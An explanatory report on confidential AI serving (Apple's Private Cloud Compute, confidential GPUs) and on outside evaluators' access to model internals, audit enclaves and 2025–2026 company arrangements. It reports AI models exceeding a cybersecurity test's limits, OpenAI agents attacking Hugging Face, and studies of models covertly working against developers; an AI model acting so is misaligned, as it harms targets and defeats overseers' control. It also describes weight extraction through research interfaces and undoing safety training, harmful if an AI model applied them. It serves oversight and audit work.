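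Apple's engineers still need some information from the nodes to run the service. A node can send out only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance, and it has no general log in which any program can write anything. A program called splunkloggingd filters these logs and metrics to prevent accidental disclosure, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. An engineer investigating a fault can't add a line that prints the user's prompt, because that would require a new version of the software.

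Apple can still change some settings while a node is running. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an update to Apple's security guide on 7 July 2026. The contents list it saved includes a page on these settings, an appendix listing the programs that use them, and a page on the nodes' "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities". The settings deserve as much attention from reviewers as the software, since they can affect a node's behaviour after it starts.

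#### How outsiders inspect it

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, and a customer's device sends data only to a node that can prove it is running published software. Apple would therefore have to publish any build containing a debugger before customers' devices would use it. Willison (2024), a software developer, considered this promise and its technical enforcement the most impressive part of the design.

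In the hospital example, this would make the hook easier to discover, but a researcher would still have to examine the right image and understand what the hook does.

Apple's Virtual Research Environment lets researchers run the published software on their own computers, where they can send it requests, attach a debugger and replace some of its programs with their own. They can also study what SecurityWeek reports was the first virtual copy of the Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's chips that protects keys. Researchers can therefore still debug the software, but on a copy that holds no customer data.

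Apple has released source code only for certain components, including those that check attestations and filter logs. Researchers have to analyze the rest as compiled programs, which takes much longer. Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Gu and colleagues had fewer resources when they studied NVIDIA's GPUs, since they had no virtual copy of the firmware and had to infer what it did from the outside.

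Apple also publishes SOC 3 reports, a standard type of report in which an outside accountant assesses a company's controls. Apple (2026) covers the system that provisions PCC for the year to 30 April 2026, using criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. Such a report can give customers some confidence in how Apple prepares the nodes, which attestation can't fully show. It doesn't cover the code that answers requests, so it doesn't replace the researchers' work.

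Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and also uses attestation to let a customer's device check the servers.

### Finding faults without a live debugger

Engineers who can't open a shell on a production server have three main ways to find a fault, and each misses something.

Operators can collect fixed metrics, such as failed requests, time to first token and free GPU memory. These would quickly reveal the slowdown that Zhao and colleagues caused in vLLM, but not the corrupted cache that led to wrong answers without raising an error. To detect that fault, operators would have to build a check into the image beforehand, such as SGLang's canary for the KV cache.

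Engineers can also reproduce the problem on a separate test machine by starting the same image, putting the GPU in CC-DevTools mode and sending invented prompts. NVIDIA designed this mode to help developers investigate slow performance they see in CC-On. Customers' software will reject the test machine, so there is little risk that real data will reach it by mistake.

A replay is most useful when engineers know which request caused the fault. On an ordinary server, they could get that request from SGLang's crash dump. On a confidential server, exporting the dump would expose the text the system is meant to protect. A customer can agree to share the request but may not know it caused the fault, especially if the fault depended on other customers' requests in the same batch. Engineers could instead look for such faults with a fuzzer such as GRIEF, which needs no customer data.

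The remaining option is emergency access, in which a named engineer gets a shell for a limited time and the system logs what they do. This is common in ordinary data centres and deters casual misuse, but it fits badly with attestation. If the approved image contains the emergency shell, every client that accepts the image also accepts the shell, and the log can reveal misuse only after it has happened. If the engineer can use the shell to erase the log, the operator needs to store the log on another machine.

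An operator can avoid this by taking the faulty machine out of service, resetting it and starting a separate debug image that clients reject. The reset protects customers by erasing their data, but it also erases the state the engineer wanted to examine. The method therefore works for a fault that soon returns after the reset, such as a failing memory chip, but helps little with one that appears once a month under heavy traffic.

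Operators also have fewer tools than on an ordinary GPU. The first general release of the H100's confidential features supported profiling and GPU crash dumps but not cuda-gdb, NVIDIA's interactive debugger (NVIDIA, 2024). According to the 2025 release notes, no profiling tools are supported in the mode that connects eight Hopper GPUs. An operator whose model is too large for one GPU therefore can't profile it in the configuration that customers use, and has to measure it with confidential computing off and assume the results still apply.

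Repairs also take longer. An engineer can change a setting or add a line of logging on an ordinary server and see the effect within minutes. On an attested server, the same change may require a new image, which someone must build, test and add to the approved list before any client will accept it. This makes it necessary in practice to follow OpenSSF's advice to rely on staged testing and good logs, because a metric the developers forgot to include will not be available until the next release.

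## How researchers and auditors get access to model internals

Apple's virtual copy lets outsiders debug its server software without reaching any customer's data. When outsiders study a model, the company usually wants to keep the weights secret as well. Some researchers avoid this problem by downloading models with public weights. Others send their experiments to a server that holds the model, and a few evaluators now work inside the companies.

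### What each kind of access makes possible

An audit is a structured evaluation meant to identify a system's risks. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that public audits of the leading models had mostly used black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads the answers. They distinguish it from four other kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
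|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, and attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as token probabilities | Attacks that use those values as a guide |
| De facto white-box | The results of any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on activations, interpretability research and further training |
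| White-box | The whole model | The same tests, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Checks on how the company built the model, and better-targeted tests |

Gradients account for much of the difference between black-box and white-box tests. A gradient lists how much a result would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. In the toy model with two answers, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the activation. The gradient is (1, −2), so lowering the second number favours "yes" twice as much as raising the first by the same amount. Without the gradient, the auditor would have to test a change to each number separately. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that means 4,096 trials for a single step of the search. Computing the gradient takes only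 a few times as much computation as running the model once.

Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Researchers instead use gradients to choose which tokens to swap, or they attack the activations directly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models, including handwritten prompts, work about as well as white-box ones. But white-box attacks also produce gibberish prompts that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

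Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule it out. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor might worry that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not doing this. This is better evidence than many even-handed answers, although a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

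An auditor who is allowed to train the model further can look for abilities that its refusals normally hide. Researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by training it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what the model could help someone do if they stole its weights.

Some problems are easiest to find in the company's records. Researchers found child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets by examining the datasets directly. Source code and settings also save auditors time, because fine-tuning a large model from scratch can require weeks or months of adjustments that the developer has already made.

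*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because black-box tests carry less risk than deeper access, work on any kind of model and measure what the system does in use. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because Casper and colleagues don't propose to give up black-box tests. They want auditors to have more access when the stakes justify more scrutiny, and to state in their reports what access they had.

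Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, look for the least access that would still let outsiders do useful research. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and allows specific people to use the model in specific ways. They distinguish sampling answers, inspecting internal values (read access), modifying those values (write access), and fine-tuning. None of these uses requires the researcher to take a copy of the model or run arbitrary code on the server that holds it.

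### The case for restricting access

The main security concern is theft of a model's weights, which a company can't recall once they are stolen. Each interface built for researchers is another that an attacker could misuse. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, catalogues 38 ways to steal weights and advises companies to keep few copies, give few people access and harden every interface to the model.

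An interface can give away weights without ever returning them. Suppose a research interface for the toy model returns both the last layer's activation and the resulting scores. For one prompt the activation is (2, 1) and the scores are 2 for "yes" and 2 for "no". For another, the activation is (1, 3) and the scores are 1 and 6. If the unknown row of weights for "yes" is (a, b), then

2a + b = 2 and a + 3b = 1

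so a = 1 and b = 0. The same steps give (0, 2) for "no", and two prompts have revealed the whole matrix.

Carlini and colleagues saw only logits, so they could recover the last layers of OpenAI's models only up to an unknown change of coordinates. Access to activations removes that uncertainty and extends the attack to any matrix whose inputs and outputs the interface returns. If each input has 4,096 numbers, about 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough to recover the matrix, and one long document could supply them. Casper and colleagues warn of this risk and add that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm. Checking whether a research interface shares weights is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is safe.

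A company can also limit how much data leaves its servers. Anthropic included such a limit in the ASL-3 security measures it activated in 2025. With a combined limit of one gigabyte a day, outside researchers would need more than two years to copy a model with 405 billion weights, which takes up 810 gigabytes. But a gigabyte holds the complete activations of a 46-layer model with a width of 4,096 for only about 2,650 tokens, or a few pages of text. A limit that protects the weights well would therefore slow legitimate research, unless researchers reduce the activations to scores before exporting them.

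Outside testing also creates risks other than theft. Testers sometimes need a version of the model with weaker safeguards to measure what it can do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls combined with the abilities of recent models.

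Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking secrets than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. Financial auditors also see confidential information, and contracts, professional standards and conflict-of-interest laws hold them accountable for it. This is a fair answer to concerns about a few people working under contract, but it doesn't cover a research interface with hundreds of users, any of whom could lose a password.

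### Open models and remote experiments

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and install any hooks they like without asking permission. Most of the steering studies were done this way. There are no secret weights to leak, but the largest models need expensive hardware.

Open models may not behave like the most advanced closed ones, and exact figures don't carry over between them. How much steering weakens a Qwen model's refusals, for example, is a poor guide to how much it would weaken Claude's or Gemini's. Methods developed on open models have carried over better. Carlini and colleagues checked their extraction method on open models, where they knew the right answers, before they used it on OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacking an open model and reusing the result. Open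 models are therefore good for developing tests, but someone still has to run those tests on the closed model itself.

The National Deep Inference Facility (NDIF), a US research service based at Northeastern University, removes the need for expensive hardware. It hosts large open-weight models, and researchers send it experiments written with NNsight, one of the research tools that Blum and colleagues compared for speed. In the design that the developers published in 2024, an experiment has five steps:

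1. The researcher writes Python code that names a layer and states what to read or change there.
2. NNsight records the requested operations, and the order in which they depend on each other, as an "intervention graph". The researcher's computer doesn't need the weights.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
4. NDIF runs the model and carries out the operations when it reaches the named layers.
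5. NDIF returns the values that the researcher asked to save.

In the toy model, a graph could subtract 1 from the activation's second number, as the hook did in the steering example, and save the scores.

The intervention graph is also a security measure. NDIF receives a description of operations on the model's numbers, such as adding or multiplying, and can refuse any operation it doesn't recognise. A server can't screen a pickled function this way, such as the one in Messenger's vLLM example. The protection depends on which operations are permitted, since an operation that loads a file unsafely would allow the attacks the graph was meant to prevent. NDIF also has to limit each experiment's memory and running time, and keep one researcher's edits from affecting another's results when both share a copy of the model.

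The same approach could give auditors de facto white-box access to a closed model. But the company would also have to forbid operations that return weights, and combinations of operations that would let an auditor calculate them.

### Research APIs and audit enclaves

With a research API, the company decides in advance which internal values it will return. A researcher logs in, sends a prompt and chooses which of those values to receive, such as the activations of one layer or the probabilities of the top 100 tokens. The server checks the researcher's permissions and remaining data allowance, runs the model, records the request and returns the values. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users have.

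The company can run the auditors' API on a separate server, so that the hooks never become part of the system that answers customers. However, auditors can only make the requests that the API supports. An auditor who suspects a problem in layer 30 can't investigate it if the API returns data only from layer 20. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which the company can object to a particular request and have somebody adjudicate the dispute. GovAI raised the possibility of having a neutral third party make a related decision about which uses of a model to permit.

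Sometimes the auditor has secrets too. If a company sees the test questions beforehand, it can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An audit enclave uses confidential computing to keep the questions from the company and the weights from the auditor:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. A confidential machine starts the program and issues an attestation report.
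3. Each side checks the report. The company then releases the key to the encrypted weights, and the auditor releases the key to the encrypted questions.
4. The program decrypts both inside the machine and runs the test.
5. The machine sends out only the results that the two sides agreed on, such as a score for each category of question.

The agreed result can still leak information. A dishonest auditor could write a program that hides pieces of the weights in the decimal places of a score, so the company has to read the code carefully and round the results. Flaws in the hardware could also expose either side's secrets.

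Enclaves suit a fixed test better than open-ended research, because each new question may require a new program and another round of approval. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal that would ease this by giving auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. Auditors would write and debug their tests there, then submit the finished code to run on the real model and data.

### Working inside the company

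An evaluator who works on site on a company computer can investigate unexpected results within the agreed scope, without the model weights leaving the building. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

The company normally agrees on the scope with the evaluators, screens their staff and supplies the equipment. It usually reads the report before publication and removes confidential information.

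| Arrangement | What outsiders can study | What can leak | Who chooses the questions | Does the copy match the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open model | Everything in the model | No secret weights | The researcher | Only if someone deploys that model unchanged |
| NDIF | Activations, and the effects of changing them | Other researchers' experiments, if NDIF fails to separate them | The researcher, within the permitted operations | Only if someone deploys that model unchanged |
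| Research API | The values on the company's menu | Weights that users can calculate from those values | Mostly the company | Users have to trust the company or ask for a hash |
| Audit enclave | Whatever the approved program measures | Little beyond the agreed results, unless the code or hardware is flawed | Both sides together | Yes, if the program checks the weights against the deployed model's hash |
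| Working inside the company | Models, code, records and staff | Trade secrets that evaluators remember | The evaluators, within the agreed scope | The evaluators can check, if the scope allows it |

A separate copy may differ from the production model even when the weights are identical, because the production service adds filters, a system prompt and perhaps an adapter, and may connect the model to tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to represent a product that can browse the web or edit files.

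Auditors can address much of the possible mismatch between their copy of a model and the public service by comparing hashes of the weights, adapters and templates, then sending the same prompts to both. If the hashes match but the answers differ by more than numerical noise, the surrounding system is probably responsible. Black-box tests are most useful here because they measure the service that customers use. A difference can also help, because an auditor who turns off the copy's filters can see how much of the safety depends on them.

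### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Many outside evaluators received models before release. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI stated that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. Evaluators with only an early checkpoint could not have been sure that their findings applied to the finished model.

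According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later tested the released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers, but found otherwise after further analysis.

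METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had some of the deepest access. For its review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed important employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and companies often hide it from customers or show only a summary.

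In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before it was published.

The following month, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used its computers, which stayed there. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary,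 and they could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

None of these descriptions mentions activations. The evaluators received models, hidden reasoning, documents, code and conversations with staff. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is mostly outside-the-box access with some grey-box access. Such material can show an auditor a lot about a company's safety practices, but the auditor can't use it to run the gradient-based attacks or the tests for the absence of faults that are the main reasons for white-box access.

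### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent auditors or evaluators.

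The negotiations that followed were mainly about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

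#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Not being able to see the architecture could prevent some white-box research, because an activation is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the model produced it.

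Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the first level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR is at the third level, which combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to those at the second.

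METR published its first results under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

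In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

#### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms vary, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the extracts collected by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds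 Good Evaluators*, show:

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, with six people for four months | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
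| Transluce, for six weeks from early December | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own software |

Goodfire's project is the clearest case of outsiders studying a leading company's model through its internal values. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but the project's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

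Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with employees who are not on an approved list. It can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

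Several researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomed the projects but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The critics are right that the published terms give assessors much less than employee-like access.

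### Whether company control biases the findings

In all these arrangements, the company chose the evaluators and agreed to the scope. It could favour friendly evaluators or steer evaluators away from awkward questions, and those who hope to be invited back may soften their conclusions.

Financial ties can add to the pressure on evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

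METR and Transluce reduce this conflict by refusing payment for their evaluations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies supply only model access and the tokens needed to use the models. Access on a company's terms doesn't always produce a favourable verdict. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey.

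The newer agreements also let evaluators explain the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm a statement. Readers then know that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds. A neutral body that chose the evaluators and settled disputes over access would address the problem more directly. Financial auditing already has part of this arrangement, since US auditors must register with a public oversight board and follow its standards.

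### What the law requires

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model without relying on the provider's voluntary cooperation. The office can do this if the provider's documents don't show whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

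The article doesn't mention activations or weights, but its wording seems broad enough to include a research API or an on-site inspection. When the Commission requests access, it has to give its reasons and set a deadline. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

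Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For routine evaluations, the Code says signatories should give outside evaluators of the riskiest models appropriate access, but it leaves open what counts as appropriate. A company could claim to meet the standard whether it offers activations or only an ordinary API with the filters turned off.

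Illinois has an AI audit law, SB 315, but how much an auditor can establish under any such law depends on the access the auditor gets. If the law leaves access to a contract, the company and its auditor will have to negotiate over checkpoints, staff interviews and redactions, much as OpenAI and its assessors did in the autumn of 2026.
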